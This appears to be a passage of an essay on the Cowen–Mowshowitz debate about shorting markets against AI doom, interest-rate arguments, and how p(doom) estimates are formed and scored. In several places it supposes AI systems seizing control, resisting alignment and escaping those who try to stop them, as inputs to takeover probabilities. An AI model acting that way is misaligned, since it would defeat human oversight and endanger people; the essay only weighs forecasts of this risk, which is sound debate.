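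Cowen also answered several objections that Rob Wiblin had collected from the blog's comments. If people don't know which stocks to short, he wrote, they can't think the risk is very systemic. If they are unsure about the timing, they can still buy puts, and the contracts don't need to last ten years. If they pay for the puts out of savings and the world ends suddenly, they haven't consumed any less. That last point is true, but they could have given the money to safety research instead.

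### A boom before the catastrophe

The science writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen's combination of puts and a long portfolio covers the boom, but it helps in the extinction scenario only if a crash comes first.

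In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that safety-minded people have mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, or to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommend call options, which pay if an index rises above a set price. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this carries some chance of extinction, but the transformation matters more to an investor. Yglesias describes the opposite view as "it's all a bubble".

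Cowen gives long positions little weight as evidence of belief, because someone who buys shares for a bad reason still earns a normal return. That argument is fair for a broad index fund but less so for call options far out of the money, which expire worthless unless the market surges.

The blog Model Thinking made the case for staying long more formally in *The end times portfolio is long*, which *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints in part. In its model, an investor divides money between a safe bond, an AI stock and a non-AI stock. The best division doesn't depend on how heavily the investor discounts the future, so a high p(doom) is no reason to own fewer stocks. The textbook rule for a single risky asset shows why:

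share of wealth in stocks = (μ − r) / (ησ²)

Here μ is the expected return on stocks, r is the return on the bond, σ measures how much stock returns vary, and η is the investor's aversion to risk. With a 7% return on stocks, a 2% return on the bond, σ of 20% and η of 2, the investor should hold 62.5% in stocks. The chance of being dead in ten years doesn't appear in the formula, though it is a reason to spend more now. But the result relies on stocks having the same expected return and risk every year, which leaves out the crash that Cowen thinks worried people should expect.

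### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz answered the 2024 version of the challenge in *AI #88* (2024), under the heading "I Was Tricked Into Talking About Shorting the Market Again". He first argued that people insure a house because they will badly need money if it burns down, but they will need none after doom. Risk aversion therefore can't justify overpaying for puts, which make sense only as a profitable bet. They would have to be cheap enough to beat other investments after accounting for taxes, trading costs and the chance that the seller can't pay or the money comes too late to use. He added that nobody should buy life insurance without a beneficiary they care about.

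Mowshowitz also thought the argument proved too much. A reader recalled hearing Cowen cite 30-year mortgage rates as evidence against catastrophic risk in a talk in July 2008. Mowshowitz was already worried about AI then, but he knew of nobody who thought there was much chance that markets would price in doom by 2009, so shorting would have been foolish. He asked whether Alan Turing, who had set out a basic version of the worry in the 1950s, should have been short as well. He noted that even people who are right can lose by being early, like the investor in *The Big Short* who almost went broke betting against American housing.

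Mowshowitz quoted Yudkowsky's warning that it is almost never fair to conclude that people don't believe their own predictions because they haven't followed some market strategy. The strategy may lose money even if the prediction comes true. Yudkowsky does think it is fair to challenge people to bet on exactly what they predict. He asked what markets did during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also knew nobody who had predicted how share prices would fall and then rebound in a Covid pandemic, and said that those who profited from foreseeing Covid made more direct bets, such as shorting cruise lines. The physicist Leo Szilard knew in 1933 that nuclear weapons were possible and didn't make a fortune from it.

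In a direct bet on extinction, the optimist has to pay first, and the worried person repays a larger sum if humanity is still alive at the deadline. In the comments on one such bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, readers discussed how to guarantee repayment. One commenter argued that Colbourn would do better to give money to the campaign group PauseAI than to lock up more than twice that amount to raise it.

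Mowshowitz agreed that the market isn't pricing in existential risk, but said that it isn't pricing in the benefits of AI either, which makes it hard to know what to trade. He added that worried people also have to prepare for futures without doom, in which running out of money would hurt far more than some extra spending now would help. The same money might do more good if spent trying to prevent a catastrophe. Cowen had named the writer Aella as someone who was in essence short, and Mowshowitz replied that there were many others.

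He also asked Cowen to say exactly what people should buy. The best suggestions he had seen were puts on the S&P 500 or long-dated options that pay when markets become volatile. He conceded that puts very far out of the money, combined with a long portfolio, would be "technically correct" if the price was reasonable. Cowen proposed something close to this two years later, so they seem to disagree less about the trade than about whether failing to make it reveals anything.

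### What the puts would have to pay

Suppose someone puts the probability of doom within ten years at 10% and spends $5,000 a year on puts. Suppose also that half of the paths to doom include a market crash early enough to collect. The chance of a useful payout is then 5%, and ten years of premiums cost $50,000. If we ignore other crashes, discounting and any premiums saved after a payout, the buyer breaks even when

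0.05 × payout = $50,000

The payout therefore has to be $1 million, or 200 times one year's premium. Other beliefs give very different answers:

| p(doom) within ten years | Doom paths with a crash in time | Chance of a payout | Payout needed, in yearly premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 200 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 33 |
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 333 |

Someone at 60% who expects a sudden takeover has less reason to buy than someone at 10% who expects visible trouble.

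The price of the puts matters as much. Suppose an index is at 100 and a one-year put lets its owner sell at 60. If the put costs 0.20, an invented figure, the index has to fall to 20 for the put to pay 40, or 200 times its price. If it costs 0.40, even a fall to zero pays only 150 times its price. Some of Cowen's critics say that markets are bad at pricing risks of this kind, and he answers that this is all the more reason to buy. He is right if the sellers charge too little, but they also charge for the risk of ordinary crashes and may charge too much for it.

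Buying insurance at an expected loss can still be sensible. Mowshowitz is right that a payout at the moment of extinction is worthless, but Cowen has in mind a payout during the crash before it. The buyer might then be out of work and short of savings, and would value money more than they do today. If a dollar in the crash is worth three times as much to them as a dollar now, the payout needed in the first example falls from 200 yearly premiums to about 67. They might even spend the payout on preventing the catastrophe.

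I think this is the best argument for following Cowen's advice. But it applies just as well to someone who expects AI to cause nothing worse than a deep recession, so we can't infer much about a person's p(doom) from whether they buy.

### The argument from interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made a related argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about what savers as a whole expect. They argued that if transformative AI were close, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be high, whether the AI turned out well or badly. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

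A simple version of the standard model is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × expected growth

Here θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, θ of 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10% instead, the rate rises to 11%. If they expect growth of 2% but a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8%.

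Chow and his co-authors found that real interest rates had historically been correlated with later growth, and calculated that Ajeya Cotra's estimates of when advanced AI will arrive implied much higher rates than the market's. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years. Either transformative AI was further off, or investors were badly underestimating it and anyone who knew better could profit. The argument later became an academic paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) summarizes the paper as concluding that, if we believe the markets, AGI "is not coming for some time".

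Interest rates are evidence about when AI will arrive, and only indirectly about p(doom). Low rates count against both an imminent boom and imminent extinction, and high rates wouldn't show which one savers expected. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could have a p(doom) of 60% and not be surprised by today's rates.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *On AI and Interest Rates*, denied that investors had considered the possibility and rejected it. "There is no one in the market to price this in," he wrote. Many traders at the firm Jane Street knew about AI's potential, but almost all their trades ended too soon for it to matter. He noted that share prices had kept rising until 20 February 2020, just before the pandemic crash. He also thought that the few investors who accepted the argument had better options than betting on rates, a bet he expected to return only about 10%. They could buy companies that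 would profit from AI, or borrow at a low fixed rate. He had taken out a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021, partly because of AI, and said it had earned him more than all his other income since.

Other critics doubt that AI would raise interest rates. James Miller suggested that companies might cancel factories they expected AI to make obsolete, and so borrow less. The risk of a disaster that people would survive can also lower rates by encouraging them to save. Another problem, according to the 2025 Marginal Revolution post, is that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, people who expect AI to produce an expensive treatment for ageing might save for it.

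Cowen has changed his forecast for real interest rates. In Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), he was "less convinced" that rates would rise, as standard models predict, because the owners of capital capture little of the gain from fundamental innovations. In a March 2024 Bloomberg column, which appears on Advisor Perspectives as *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates*, he made the "bold prediction" that real rates would rise for a considerable time. He explained in *Will strong AI raise or lower interest rates?* that a true AI boom would create extremely high demand for capital spending. If so, rates could rise because companies are borrowing to build data centres, even if few savers expect to become rich or to die.

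## What published p(doom) figures measure

Published estimates run from near zero to 99.99%, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives as the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure. Some of that gap is real disagreement, and the rest is there because people are answering different questions.

### Which outcome, by when, and on what condition

In 2023, Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave separate probabilities for different outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists his probability of an AI takeover as 22%. He also gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either number could fairly be called his p(doom).

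The time span varies just as much. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) distinguishes the chance that AI kills us within five or ten years from the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. He adds in a footnote that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that it ever happens. A risk of 10% in every decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, so an estimate of 10% per decade can imply more risk than an estimate of 50% by 2100. Few people expect the risk to be that steady, but a figure without a time span is hard to interpret.

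Many figures also assume that somebody builds superhuman AI. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects us to lose control of it permanently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as adding that most people could then die. His prediction is conditional, so his overall p(doom) could still be low if he expected alignment to improve in time.

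This ambiguity does little to support Cowen's position, because a clearer question would fix it. Mowshowitz can still reasonably ask for a number if people say what they are counting as doom.

### A survey of people who already worry

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is higher than the median.

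The question specified a date and an outcome but didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking mostly of things like nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment. This respondent thought a disempowered humanity might still have a good future, so on that view part of the 25% isn't doom.

The bigger problem is who attended. People who think the risk is 0.1% rarely make a career of reducing it, so they don't get invited. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, given them memos defending those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts worried people, but doubted that the memos had mattered that much, since many guests probably answered the poll before reading them.

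The median therefore measures what a worried community believes, not the risk itself. If anything, the spread favours Cowen, because even people selected for broadly similar views gave answers to the same question that differed by a factor of nineteen.

### What insiders said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprints replies from two colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, but gave no number.

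Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once refused to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he thought asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. He has since put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Hubinger and Nanda each gave a minimum. "At least 10%" could mean 12% or 80%, so someone who says it claims to know much less than someone who gives a single figure. But it is enough for Mowshowitz's purpose, because a risk of at least 10% is not a "distant possibility".

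These figures may also hide some agreement. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, commenting on the February survey, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time, though possibly centuries later. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction. That is close to Hubinger's 10%, so he and Shlegeris may expect much the same thing.

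Inside a lab, as Axios puts it, 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty", but outsiders take it for a tested failure rate reported by a safety engineer. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but rests on no data. She also gives the deadline as 2030, although Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies expertise, and that no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI.

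That is a reason to label a guess as a guess, which some people do. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, gives 10% to 20% and says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Mowshowitz could cite Hinton's willingness to give a number, and Cowen could cite his admission that it is a guess.

### No reference class, no theory, no score

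In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case against using such guesses. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that all of them fail for AI.

Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, but the available reference classes (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, deadly accidents) give no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They can also derive the probability from a theory. This is roughly how astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids, extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts using the relationship between size and frequency. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. Finally, forecasters can point to their track records, as good election forecasters do. But skill at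 predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate tiny risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate that last point with two imaginary forecasters. One always knows the true probability. The other does too, but never says less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which averages the squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

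The example is about errors below one percentage point. Someone who says 30% for things that happen 1% of the time would be found out after a handful of comparable questions, if such questions existed. The p(doom) figures in the news are hard to check mainly because there are no comparable questions to score them against.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in some circles. This is a reason to distrust the average, as is Cowen's explanation of why people become pessimistic.

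Their conclusion supports Cowen's refusal to give a number, at least where governments are concerned. They think a state needs reasons it can explain to its citizens before it restricts them, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, and that a hunch isn't such a reason. The same objection applies to Cowen's description of the risk as "distant". They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise.

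Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further and argues that a p(doom) can't be wrong. If someone says 30% and all goes well, the outcome is still consistent with their estimate, which gave it a 70% chance. The essay recommends testing smaller claims instead, such as whether a certain kind of training produces deceptive models. It points out that governments already prepare for pandemics without a single overall probability, by funding several approaches and setting thresholds for observable harm.

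The advice about smaller claims is good, but the charge is too strong for a p(doom) with a date. Suppose you have equal confidence in two forecasters, one who gives doom a 60% chance this decade and one who gives it 1%. If the decade passes safely, Bayes' rule raises your confidence in the second forecaster from 50% to about 71%. Evidence can therefore correct a dated p(doom), though slowly, and nobody would be left to record the result if doom happened.

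### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky agrees that the danger is great, so his complaints about p(doom) can't be meant to play it down. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints the thread in which he made them.

He first objects that the number leaves out what people do. Suppose, with invented figures, that doom has a 60% chance if companies race and a 10% chance under a treaty, and that a treaty has a 50% chance of happening. The p(doom) is then 35%, which doesn't show that a treaty would remove most of the risk. He also points out that people with the same number may have very different models. Two people at 20% would want different laws if one feared a sudden takeover and the other a slow loss of influence to competing AIs.

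Stating a probability well also takes skill, and most people have never practised matching their stated confidence to how often they turn out to be right. Yudkowsky thinks of such beliefs as rough log-odds, a scale on which going from 1% to 10% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 92%. He doesn't force his own intuitions into that form, and he says p(doom) now works like "some sort of weird astrological sign".

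Cowen can use the point about skill to support his case. But Yudkowsky also asks for the probability of doom conditional on action, which means giving two estimates instead of a single p(doom), one if people act and one if they don't. Someone needs both to judge whether a delay is worthwhile, so Yudkowsky is asking for more of the numerical estimates that Mowshowitz wants.

### What defenders say the number is for

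Liron Shapira asks guests on his show, Doom Debates, for their p(doom). He concedes that if everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or dispute the idea of giving a probability. He says asking may yield only about one bit of information, but an important one. For example, he found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had said over 90% and Ball under 0.1%. He thinks that difference explains most of their disagreement about policy.

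*In partial defence of p(doom)* uses the question in much the same way, to decide what to talk about. It suggests discussing practical steps with an AI company employee who answers 80%. It treats an employee who answers less than 1% as someone who probably doesn't know the arguments and needs to hear them first.

Other defenders argue that statements like "I'm worried about AI" are vague too, and that words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, since numbers let people check whether their beliefs fit together.

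These replies show that giving a number in conversation can reveal a disagreement, which is what Mowshowitz wanted when he asked to talk price. They don't show that either party's number is any good, and the next piece of evidence casts doubt on the idea that a low number signals ignorance.

### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity. They discussed the questions in four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

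The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but the gap hardly closed, and the organisers wrote that "few minds were changed".

Most of the superforecasters therefore gave answers below 1% after long exposure to the other side's arguments, though they may still have been wrong. Their question was also narrower than what most people mean by p(doom). The forecaster Peter Wildeford, for example, has put doom at 20% to 30% and extinction below 5%.

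By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 forecasting questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, the experts more so.

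When the institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-term risks, it found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried, so accuracy on these questions gives little reason to think the experts' 3% was nearer the truth. Someone can also be wrong about how fast AI improves without being wrong about whether it kills everyone.

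This is the best available evidence on whether anyone's long-run forecasts deserve to be believed, and so far it hasn't shown that anyone's do. Cowen could take that as support for agnosticism, but it doesn't support his claim that catastrophe is distant, because the people who thought it most distant had just been badly surprised by AI. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### How one estimate went from 3% to 17%

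Liam Robins, who was a mathematics student when he first published his p(doom), shows every step of his calculation. He uses Shapira's list of eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "unaligned ASI will spare us" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), any of which would be a reason not to expect doom. He merges two of the claims and gives each a probability, except for one that he leaves unquantified.

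In Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the main path to doom needs eight things to go wrong:

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.99 ≈ 33%

Robins puts p(doom) at 42.22%, which he calls his inside view. Most of that comes from a sequence in which AGI arrives by 2040, goes far beyond human intelligence, can do physical harm, doesn't become good by becoming intelligent, tries to take over, resists alignment, escapes anyone who tries to stop it, and doesn't spare us. The other 9 percentage points come from futures in which AI is aligned or harmless but things go badly anyway.

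A year earlier, his estimate was about 37.5%. He has since cut the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, and the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%. Either change alone would have added about 4.4 points. He also raised the chance that people would catch and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%, after seeing how companies and officials reacted to recent accidents. That change alone would have subtracted about 3.5 points.

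But his published figure rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly because he changed what he did after the multiplication. In 2025 he thought 37.5% was far too high, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem to be. Together these cut it by 91%. He called them Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds would have given about 5.1%.

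In 2026 he dropped the discounts for history and for the insiders, who by then were sounding alarms. He took a weighted average instead, with 40% of the weight on his own view and 60% on the superforecasters' latest median of 0.88%. Separating the two changes shows how little the evidence about AI contributed:

| Inside view | With the 2025 discounts | With the 2026 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 inputs (37.5%) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
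| 2026 inputs (42.2%) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

An earlier title gave 2.76%. Robins used the same discounts then, but he put the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe at 50%, which he later halved. The difference seems to come from one component, the chance that AGI is aligned by default, which fell from 40% to 15%. That raised the inside view from 30.63% to about 37.5%, and the result to 3.38%. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a single conversation moves Robins from 3% to 8%.

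The 2026 average also depends heavily on how Robins combined the estimates. The superforecasters' 0.88% is for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite what he was estimating. He admits that the 60% weight he gave them is largely arbitrary. With the 80% weight he says he gave them the year before, the average would be about 9%. If he kept 60% but averaged the log-odds, which he mentions as an alternative, it would be about 4.9%.

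Robins's estimate of 17.42% is a strong example of what Cowen calls precision without knowledge, because it has two decimal places even though a choice of method can move it by twelve points. But readers can find and dispute that choice only because Robins wrote everything down, and Mowshowitz is right that nobody can do the same with "distant possibility". Robins's advice barely changed when his estimate rose from 2.76% to 17.42%. He already thought we should try to lower the odds at the earlier figure, and he now wants policymakers to take the risk seriously.
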